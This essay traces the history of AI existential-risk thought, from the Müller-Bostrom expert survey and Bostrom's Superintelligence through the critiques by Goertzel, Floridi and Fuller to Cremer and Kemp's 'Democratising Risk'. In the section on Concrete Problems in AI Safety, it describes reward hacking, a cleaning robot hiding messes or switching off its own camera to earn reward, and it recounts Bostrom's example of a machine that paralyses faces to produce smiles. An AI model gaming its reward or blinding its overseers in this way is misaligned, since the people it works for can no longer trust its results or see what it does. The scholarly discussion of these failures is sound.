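When the papers came out as a book, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) removed "general" from the title of his editorial, though he still wrote about systems that significantly surpass human intelligence. The contents listed by the publisher, CRC Press, include a chapter that was not in the journal, "Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Artificial Intelligence". Its joking title reused the discredited word "singularity" within two years.

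### A survey of experts

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups to find out what AI experts thought, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They coined the term because they thought familiar ones, including "singularity" and even "artificial intelligence", would associate the survey with particular groups or opinions.

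| Group | Invited | Responded | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Participants in the 2012 Oxford conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
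| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

Each respondent divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The last column gives the average share that went to the two worst, so the 31 per cent figure is not the proportion of experts who expected disaster. "Extremely bad", which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe, received 18 per cent overall, and the two good outcomes together received 52 per cent.

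The respondents thought a very rapid rise to superintelligence unlikely. Their median estimates were a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty years. The most cited authors gave lower median estimates, of 5 and 50 per cent.

The survey's main weakness is who answered it. About two-thirds of the responses came from two groups of people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and these groups gave the gloomiest answers. Of the 100 most cited authors, the group closest to the field's leading researchers, 71 did not reply. The invitation also said that Bostrom would use the results in a book with "Dangers" in its subtitle, which may have attracted people who already took the dangers seriously or put off those who thought the subject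 foolish.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, was one of the second kind. He refused to take part, telling Müller and Bostrom that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To check whether such refusals had distorted the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers. All three gave earlier average dates than the rest of their groups, but three answers are too few to show much, and the views of the other 25 people remained unknown.

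Excluding "never" answers also makes the dates look earlier. For the 90 per cent question, Müller and Bostrom left the 28 people who chose "never" out of the averages. They could have included these answers in the median, since "never" is later than any date.

Müller and Bostrom stressed that they wanted to measure opinion, not make well-founded predictions. Their survey showed that some well-established AI researchers gave a bad outcome a probability far above zero. Such concern was not entirely new. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

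The transhumanists were more interested than leading researchers in whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software. When asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 46 per cent of the AGI group chose it, compared with none of the most cited authors.

### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom (2014) says on the first page of *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press, that the book is not about "technological acceleration", "exponential growth" or the assorted ideas grouped under "the singularity". A few pages later, he explains that people have used "singularity" in many senses and that it has acquired an "almost millenarian" aura of techno-utopian connotations. Since most of these meanings and connotations are irrelevant to his argument, he drops the word and writes about an "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence".

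His reason is clarity. He calls the associations irrelevant but does not say they are false, so the passage does not show whether he had given up any transhumanist belief.

Bostrom also begins with figures on economic growth, although he says that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on "curve-fitting exercises". The figures come from Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Vinge's singularity on the Extropians' list. Hanson estimated that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. The change to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the change to industry made it about 140 times faster again. Another change of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days, which Bostrom gives as about two weeks. The figures make an explosion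 easier to imagine, but his later chapters do not depend on them.

Bostrom is careful about predicting when human-level machines will arrive. He writes that the expected date has receded by one year every year since the 1940s, and that it is often about two decades away. He suggests that forecasters like this distance because it is close enough to matter, far enough to allow for unimagined breakthroughs, and perhaps about as long as the rest of their careers. He adds that past forecasts being wrong does not show that AI is impossible. The pioneers underestimated the difficulty, but nobody knows by how much.

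When he did extend a trend, his forecast was too cautious. Programs that play the board game Go had been improving by about one grade a year, and he wrote that at this rate they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016.

Much of the older transhumanist subject matter is still in the book. The second chapter describes several routes to superintelligence besides AI, including whole brain emulation, the biological enhancement of human intelligence and direct links between brains and computers. Bostrom estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos could add at most about 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred about 18.8. His 1998 definition of transhumanism treated such technologies as changes that people should be free to choose, but in the book he treats them mainly as ways superintelligence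 might arrive, and asks whether speeding them up would make its arrival safer.

The "cosmic endowment" is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. Bostrom estimates that it could support about 10³⁵ human lives if people settled planets around other stars, and at least 10⁵⁸ if the lives were emulations running on computers. Both numbers measure what humanity would lose if it destroyed itself. A reader who thinks that emulated people would not be conscious or count morally can reject the larger number and still accept the smaller one. A reader who cares only about people already alive can reject both and still object to extinction. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous therefore does not depend on uploading, although Bostrom's highest estimate of what is at stake does.

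### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was unusually well placed to compare the academic version of the case for AI risk with the original. He had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, though he directed only his own AGI project there, and he chaired Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association.

In 2010 he published a blog post against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". As Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, put it, this is the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from things he had often heard:

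1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine that gets them only roughly right will soon have little respect for them.
3. Once a machine reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it.
4. Unless its designers have proved it safe, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

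Goertzel thought the first point reasonably plausible but doubted the others. He considered human values robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, partly because a proof needs a precise definition of safety, and people's ideas about safety are vague and changing. He named Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil as knowledgeable people who did not accept the Scary Idea.

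Five years later, Goertzel had changed his mind about Bostrom. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), his review of Bostrom's book, has a section headed "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". Goertzel wrote that every big idea in the book had appeared earlier somewhere in Yudkowsky's work. In his view, Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to belong to an exclusive club, while Bostrom presented closely related ideas to the "buttoned-down grown-up world" with the skill of a first-rate analytic philosopher. He admitted that this was not quite fair to Bostrom, who had contributed many detailed ideas.

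The resemblance is real, but "every" is an overstatement. Differential technological development was Bostrom's own proposal, and, as Goertzel notes, the argument behind instrumental convergence comes from Stephen Omohundro. Goertzel also attributes to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky the view that a self-modifying machine will probably drift away from its initial friendly goals, but Bostrom expected such a machine to protect its goals.

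A shared origin does not make an argument wrong, and Goertzel did not claim that it did. His more serious objection is that Bostrom moves from "possible" to "probable" without an argument. The orthogonality thesis, for example, is only about what could exist in principle. Goertzel replied that a person's head could also, in principle, spontaneously turn into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody spends much time worrying about it. He argued that engineers will build a mind, teach it and live with it, rather than draw one at random from all possible minds, and that its descendants will not be random either.

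Goertzel conceded that Bostrom never states outright that AGI developed in the ordinary way would probably kill everyone. He inferred this view from the tone and emphasis of *Superintelligence*. Chapter 8 is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and no matching chapter asks whether the default outcome is utopia.

The best reply to Goertzel is that Bostrom's practical conclusion needs less support than Goertzel supposes. Bostrom writes that an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if people knew it had only "a moderately small probability". Müller's argument about the plane makes the same point. Goertzel agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity and did not object to studying the risk. But he said Bostrom also wanted to regulate advanced AI heavily, and perhaps even restrict it to a small group of approved researchers. To justify those measures, Bostrom would need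 a better idea of how likely disaster is.

Bostrom's examples of machines that do exactly what someone asked but not what they meant are a harder problem for Goertzel's claim that teaching will make a difference. In one, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its instructions forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Goertzel answered that this problem applies only to machines that maximise an explicitly stated goal, and that a different kind of AI could absorb human values by living among people. He accepted that such a machine might still learn the wrong lesson. Today's language models learn much of their behaviour from human writing, which is closer to what Goertzel described than to Bostrom's examples, although developers also train them to earn rewards.

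Goertzel had also suggested that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. In the LessWrong discussion of his 2010 post, one commenter argued on more practical grounds that a far-sighted machine would cooperate with people because it would otherwise give up the gains from an endless partnership. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone less able. Others replied that this holds only if the stronger party cannot replace the weaker one. A superintelligence that could turn people into something more productive would compare the gains from trading with them to the value of what it could make from them.

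### Fuller asks where the cyborgs are

The sociologist Steve Fuller, who is sympathetic to transhumanism, thought Bostrom had moved too far from it. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom co-founded, Fuller called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Bostrom treated risk as a threat to prevent, while Fuller wanted people to treat it as an opportunity. Fuller called this attitude "proactionary", Max More's term for the opposite of "precautionary".

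Fuller's model was Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist who worked out in detail how society might carry on after an atomic war. None of Kahn's worst cases happened, but Fuller credited the planning for them with useful results, such as the internet. He concluded that people should imagine some disasters have already happened and redesign the world so that humanity can carry on regardless.

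He also objected that Bostrom draws a sharp line between people and superintelligent machines. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" he asked. If being human depends on the mind, not on belonging to a particular species of ape, human minds might move into machines, and the two groups would no longer be separate.

Bostrom does not seem to have replied, but his work answers both points. Kahn's method works for disasters with survivors, and Fuller himself says that the death of a large part of humanity is much more likely than the death of everyone, but existential risk is about the death of everyone. Goertzel, no pessimist, explains in his review that if 99 per cent of humanity dies, the remaining 1 per cent may recover, but if everyone dies, nobody is left to learn from the experience. Fuller's success story has a related flaw, because people can judge how the Cold War turned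 out only if humanity survived it.

In the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers cyborgs and thinks brain implants are unlikely to be the first route to superintelligence. Surgery carries medical risks, and the eye already takes in data faster than the brain can make sense of it. Even if he is wrong about implants, a separate machine with harmful goals could threaten enhanced people as well as ordinary ones, unless the enhanced people were powerful enough to stop it.

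Fuller was right about the change of emphasis. In 1998 Bostrom had listed both human enhancement and human extinction as things the future might bring. By 2014 he was writing mainly about how to avoid extinction, and the book contains little about why anyone would look forward to becoming posthuman.

### Floridi's Church of Singularitarians

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford like Bostrom, saw no separation between AI risk scholarship and singularitarianism. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (Floridi, 2015), he divided the debate into two "churches" and rejected both. The "AItheists" believe that machines can never think, so there is nothing to discuss. The "Singularitarians" believe that artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and that the present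 generation must prevent such superintelligence or make sure it is benign.

Two of Floridi's three dogmas concern the danger of AI, so his definition of a singularitarian fits AI risk scholars better than it fits Yudkowsky's singularitarians of 2000, who used the name first. Floridi counted Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk as singularitarians because they had warned about AI. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he traced the fear to Good and put everyone who believed in "true AI" and an intelligence explosion in the same church.

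Floridi attacked the singularitarians' arguments one at a time. He agreed that people would be in trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He accepted that superintelligence was possible, but only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. In his view, Moore's law did not prove their case, because growth that looks exponential often levels off. To illustrate this, he borrowed a joke from *The Economist*, which had calculated from the growing weight of farmed turkeys that they would be as big as people in 150 years. Finally, he thought the debate irresponsible because it distracted rich societies from real evils such as poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster.

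Only one direct reply to Floridi from these years deals with his arguments at any length, and it is a poor one from the trade press. The Next Web (2016) answered another of his articles by appealing to "the unrelenting logic of Moore's Law", which his turkeys were meant to ridicule, and by calling him a "Mickey Mouse" philosopher.

In an editorial written a year before Floridi's article, Müller argued that the singularity was discredited and Kurzweil careless, but that superintelligence was still a risk worth studying. Bostrom had declined to rely on growth curves. Floridi's joke therefore works against Kurzweil's method, but not against Müller's or Bostrom's arguments.

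The comparison with the Four Horsemen is also weaker than it looks, since people are trying to build AI. Floridi mentions that Google was buying AI companies "as if there were no tomorrow". He would answer that money and effort are no use when nobody knows how to begin, and this was his real disagreement with Bostrom. Müller's only evidence that the risk was probable enough to act on, and not merely possible, was expert opinion, and the survey behind it had the weaknesses described above. In 2015 it was reasonable to agree with Floridi about how far away such machines were.

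Floridi's logic has held up better than his confidence. He called concern about superintelligence "laughable" and promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a well-known Turing test competition by July 2018. No program did, but the fluent language models of the 2020s make it harder to maintain that engineers had no idea where to begin. In a later article, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, he described AI as successful agency without intelligence and still dismissed singularity scenarios as a distraction.

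The charge of distraction doesn't depend on how far away superintelligence is. Floridi wanted attention for problems such as the disruption of millions of jobs by AI, and he thought society should bear the costs of that disruption. Whether worry about extinction draws attention from such problems is a factual question, and he offered no evidence on it. Someone can worry about both, but research money and newspaper space are limited.

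### From superintelligence to cleaning robots

The next step was to describe AI safety in terms engineers could use without taking sides in these disputes. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter on robust and beneficial AI. Prominent AI researchers, Hawking and Musk signed it. The letter describes intelligence as, roughly, the ability to make good decisions, plans and inferences. It predicts huge benefits from AI and recommends research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It does not mention a singularity, superintelligence or human extinction.

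With the letter came a longer document on research priorities by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who had helped with the Oxford conference. They borrowed the vocabulary of software engineering and sorted the technical work under four headings:

- **Verification** asks whether the engineers built the system correctly, so that it meets its specification.
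- **Validity** asks whether they built the right system, since one that meets its specification may still do harm.
- **Security** is about keeping out people who would tamper with the system.
- **Control** asks whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

Validity and control correspond to the second and third steps of the argument for AI risk, that a machine's goals may differ from human goals and that people may find the machine hard to correct. Engineers had raised both concerns about ordinary software for decades. In the longer document, the three men list the intelligence explosion as one possible subject for research on control, and they also quote the 2009 AAAI panel's scepticism about it. A researcher who agreed with the panel could sign the letter and take up almost any of the work it recommended.

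*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016, went further in the same direction. Most of the six worked at Google or OpenAI, a new AI laboratory, and the others at universities. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of real AI systems, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot.

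| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | The goal is wrong |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess, or switch off its own camera, because it earns its reward for seeing no mess | The goal is wrong |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a mobile phone with the rubbish because it cannot ask its owner about every object | The goal is right but too costly to check often |
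| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket | The robot does harm while it is learning |
| Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The robot has moved to conditions it did not train for |

Reward hacking closely resembles Bostrom's example of a machine that paralyses people's faces to make them smile. Amodei and his colleagues cited Bostrom's work, but wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios such as superintelligent machines with badly specified goals. Much of the public discussion had been about such scenarios, and they wrote that bringing them in could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

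The change made the subject testable, because a graduate student in 2016 could build a simulated robot, see whether it broke the vase and try to correct its behavior, which nobody could do with a superintelligence. It also removed the part of the argument that had made AI risk seem urgent to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, since breaking a vase is not a catastrophe and none of the five problems is about a machine that resists being switched off. To get from the cleaning robot to human extinction, a reader would still have to show that the same faults persist in much more capable machines and that people could no longer stop those machines.

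## 2020 to 2022: existential risk scholars ask which transhumanist values remain

Amodei and his colleagues could write about AI accidents without discussing extinction, but existential risk scholars studied extinction and had to explain why it would be so much worse than other disasters. In 2002, Bostrom's explanation was partly that humanity would lose a posthuman future. By 2020, some people in the field were asking how much of its reasoning still depended on that idea.

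### A world that stays human and content

People might live peaceful and happy lives for as long as the Earth supports them, but never become posthuman. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on whose definition is used and on why they never became posthuman.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not specify what the potential is for, but his four classes of disaster do:

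- In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly.
- In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, meaning a society of posthumans.
- In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises, but it is a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value.

Three of the four compare the outcome with a good posthuman future. The world of contented humans is a crunch if its people cannot become posthuman. One of Bostrom's examples is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a world government keeps nearly everyone happy and society never changes. Another is "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman is so difficult that nobody ever does it. But he thought crunches were much less probable than bangs and did not want them to dominate anyone's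 thinking.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. His earlier category of "crunches" became "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Bostrom adds in a note that a mature civilisation need not use all its technologies, provided it could develop and use them quickly if it wanted to. So people who could enhance themselves but chose not to would not be stagnating. But he also wrote that permanently ruling out any such change in human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

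In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition of an existential risk, as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Cremer and Kemp write in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that Ord takes this potential to be the whole set of possible futures. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion, to decide what to do with its potential. He also warns against "desired dystopias", in which an ideology or manipulation has corrupted people's choices so much that they might, for example, "completely renounce further technological progress".

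Applied to three versions of the imagined world, the definitions give these results:

| Why people stay human | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming posthuman proves impossible | Catastrophe | No catastrophe, if people get as far as anyone could | No catastrophe, since they lose no possible future |
| They could become posthuman but keep choosing not to | No catastrophe while the choice stays open | No catastrophe while the choice stays open | No catastrophe while the choice stays open |
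| They give up further technology for good | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, if they are not yet technologically mature | Catastrophe, at least if something has corrupted their choice |

The later definitions are less transhumanist, because under them it is not a loss if people fail to become something they could never have become. But under all three, permanent restraint can still be a catastrophe. Some reference works also keep the 2002 wording. For example, the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* describes a crunch as the loss of humanity's potential "to enhance itself indefinitely".

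### Existential risk studies in three waves

One historical question is whether the field has left its transhumanist origins behind. *Ripples on the great sea of life* (Beard and Torres, 2020) divides the field's history into three waves. The first was explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. The second grew out of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The third came from contact with fields such as disaster studies and environmental science. Torres later helped coin the acronym TESCREAL, which groups transhumanism and longtermism with five other movements.

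In the book-chapter version of their history, Beard and Torres (2024) date the start of the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and trace his concept of existential risk to two sets of values, total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being, so it favours creating more happy people as well as making existing people happier. On transhumanism, they quote Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", in which an imaginary posthuman tells present-day people about pleasures beyond anything they can feel.

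Both sets of values appear in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003). As Beard and Torres explain, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars and about 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star. That gives 10²³ people per century. If their descendants turned planets into computers and ran simulated minds on them, the number could be 10³⁸ per century.

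These numbers are a stronger reason for caution than for haste, even though every century of delay loses at least 10²³ lives. Suppose, for simplicity, that a civilisation spread across the stars would last a billion years and be equally valuable in each of them. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total value, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth, as much as ten million years of delay. For this reason, Bostrom in 2013 called a delay of several million years "brief". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same argument against technology leaders who want to build AI quickly for the sake of a cosmic future. On their own assumptions, the possible loss of a galaxy for each year of delay is much smaller than the loss of the whole cosmos that extinction could bring.

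In this calculation, the transhumanist hope is a reason to develop AI slowly. It would be a reason to develop AI quickly only if the posthuman future had to include the people alive in 2002. Bostrom considered this view without adopting it. He noted that, on this view, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone alive in 2002 would have died first.

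Beard and Torres also explain why people who hoped for so much from technology became so worried about it. The technologies that could make people posthuman, such as gene editing, nanotechnology and AI, could also destroy them, so anyone who wanted the benefits had a reason to study the dangers.

Their evidence for a transhumanist first wave is good, since Bostrom stated his values openly. But they also describe an older concern about extinction that did not come from transhumanism. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan warned publicly that smoke from a nuclear war could block out sunlight. He calculated that if humanity survived on Earth for another ten million years, some 500 trillion people could be born. Beard and Bronson (2023) tell the history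 of the field through the Doomsday Clock. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, has used the clock since 1947 to show its estimate of how close the world is to destruction.

This older history explains the fear of extinction in general better than the fear of AI, which transhumanists were the first to study at length. The waves also do not show that anyone gave up transhumanism. Beard and Torres say that the waves are not schools, that later waves did not replace earlier ones, and that many scholars moved between them without changing their minds much.

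### Eighty million lives or a hundred trillion

A person can worry about extinction because it would kill everyone alive, or because it would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, a project that reduces the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation (8 billion multiplied by 0.01).

To count future people as well, Bostrom's 2013 paper assumes that the planet stays habitable for a billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, lives. His larger estimate covers minds running on computers across the reachable universe.

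| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by one percentage point | What one has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10⁹ | 80 million | Killing people is bad |
| Biological humans on Earth over the next billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ | It is also good for future people to exist, and their lives count as much as present ones |
| Emulated people throughout the reachable universe | 10⁵² | 10⁵⁰ | Minds running on computers would be conscious and count as people |

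The first row requires no transhumanist value, and 80 million lives is more than enough to justify a great deal of work on AI safety.

Counting future people changes how AI risk compares with other causes. Suppose a health charity can save 200,000 lives with a billion dollars. To do as much good for people alive now, the same money spent on AI safety has to lower the risk of extinction by one in 40,000. If 10¹⁶ future lives count as well, and the charity gets credit only for the lives it saves directly, a reduction of one in 50 billion is enough. People can sensibly argue about whether a research programme might lower the risk by one in 40,000, but almost any programme with a plausible story could claim to lower it by one in 50 billion, and nobody could show that it hadn't raised the risk by the same amount.

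Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that the recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the "astronomical scale" of the future, and that if longtermism is correct, it suggests moving a great deal of money and attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about AI risk weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive by comparison.

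The step from 8 billion lives to 10¹⁶, which changes the ranking, is not transhumanist either, because the people it adds are ordinary human beings living on Earth. Bostrom took the figure of a billion years from Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent, because it would also prevent the rest of human history. Counting emulated minds makes the number enormously larger, but even without them future people outnumber present ones by more than a million to one.

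The step is controversial for other reasons. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On his view, a person who is never born loses nothing, so the 10¹⁶ lives do not belong in the calculation. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents billions of births, so she and Narveson can both still object to an AI that kills everyone.

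### What Cremer and Kemp object to

In 2021 the existential risk scholars Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", a critique of their field. They argued that the field was still dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They describe strong longtermism as the view that in some situations people may be morally required to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future. They objected that few people hold these beliefs, that scientific-looking definitions and estimates hide them, and that the beliefs could lead to dangerous policies.

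Cremer and Kemp base part of their argument on evidence of influence. In May 2021 they found 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers, but only 24 of a paper that offered one of the few alternative frameworks. They also point to donors. By their count, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had granted $196 million by December 2021 for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work was about existential risk. Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012, but Cremer and Kemp found strong echoes of the techno-utopian approach in his essays.

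To show that the approach is unrepresentative, they cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, the broader group that includes utilitarians. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. They doubt that many people would put a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Bostrom does so in his 2013 paper, where he also describes his other classes of catastrophe as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

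Scholars who cite Bostrom's definitions do not necessarily share his hopes, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that not every publication they have in mind supports every part of the approach. The 2007 survey shows who joined a transhumanist association, but Cremer and Kemp say it is unknown how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas. They also concede that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that it is risky to let one such view guide decisions that affect everybody.

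Bostrom had given part of the answer in 2013, when he listed non-utilitarian reasons to prevent existential catastrophes. People may owe loyalty to the shared project of human history, or have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. Religious believers may think God would not want people to destroy his creation. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons support concern about extinction but do not show that nearly all value lies in the far future.

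On this point they and Bostrom are partly addressing different questions. His additional reasons are enough to make an AI that kills everyone a disaster on almost any moral view, but not to rank a one-in-50-billion reduction in the risk above saving 200,000 lives. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction. It argues that most ethical views would probably give priority to preventing extinction, but that the priority of preventing stagnation depends much more on which future one considers desirable.

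Cremer and Kemp want scholars to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct from the question of which futures would be good. An estimate of "existential risk" mixes the two. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. But his figure also covers outcomes in which people survive, so multiplying it by 8 billion doesn't give an expected number of deaths.

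Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do to protect an enormous future. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one in ten million is worth a billion lives. A government that took this literally could justify almost anything. Bostrom later proposed considering worldwide surveillance, perhaps with compulsory wearable cameras and microphones, in case someone invents an easily made weapon that can destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp fear that authoritarians would use such a system for their own purposes. Bostrom calls his priority on existential risk a rule of thumb and accepts that other moral aims matter, but he gives no rule for when those aims should take priority. Cremer and Kemp propose submitting such policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who they think would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement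 in the odds of a distant utopia.

Their complaint about AI policy is less convincing. They criticise Ord for calling AI the largest existential risk and then recommending research into making advanced AI safe, when he could have recommended delaying or stopping it. They suspect that techno-utopian beliefs explain this, because someone who holds them would also see a failure to build powerful technology as a catastrophe. Those beliefs give a reason to oppose a permanent stop, but not a delay. By Bostrom's own calculation, a person who cares only about the astronomical future should accept a very long delay in return for a small increase in safety.

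### Is "potential" a neutral word?

The main defence of the later definitions is that they leave humanity free to choose its future. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and should therefore preserve their ability to recognise it and act on it. In a note, he even wrote that humanity would ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in case it decided to do so after long and careful deliberation, though he thought this fairly unlikely.

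This answers the charge that the definitions require everyone to become posthuman. But Cremer and Kemp think the neutrality is incomplete. Ord cannot say what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is, yet he postpones that question until the threats have been dealt with. Keeping humanity's options open also requires knowing which options are worth keeping, because nobody wants to preserve the option of a permanent tyranny. Cremer and Kemp report that Ord's final chapter dwells admiringly on transhumanism and the settlement of space. They think Bostrom's 2013 definition is better than Ord's in one respect, because it is explicitly based on transhumanist values and readers who reject those values can at least see them.

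They accept that there are futures almost nobody would want, such as a nuclear winter. The harder case is a society that wants to limit itself permanently. Ord argues that giving up all further technology would ensure humanity's destruction by natural disasters. The best estimates that Cremer and Kemp cite put the risk of extinction from natural causes at no more than 0.05 per cent per century. At that rate, humanity would last about 200,000 years on average, which is only 0.02 per cent of the billion years for which the Earth may remain habitable. So anyone who values future human lives has a reason to object to giving up further technology, even if they do not want posthumans.

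Cremer and Kemp reply that people could develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every dangerous technology. If humanity did this and also irreversibly banned superintelligence, people would be about as safe from natural disasters as technology could make them, and no superintelligence could kill them. Someone who cares only about human lives on Earth might consider this an excellent outcome.

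Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, a permanent halt to creating superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe. He expects a technologically mature civilisation to be able to create superintelligent minds, so a civilisation that could never again choose to create them would not be mature. To explain why this is a loss, he would have to appeal to what superintelligence might make possible, such as posthuman lives or the settlement of other galaxies, or to the chance that later generations would have good reasons to lift the halt. The halt that MIRI now calls for does not raise this problem, because it is not meant to be permanent.

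## 2023 to 2026: the TESCREAL critique and the replies to it

In "Democratising Risk", Cremer and Kemp had complained that the study of existential risk still depended on transhumanist values. From 2023, other critics made the broader charge that the people who warn about advanced AI and the people who race to build it belong to the same ideological family, and that this family descends from eugenics.

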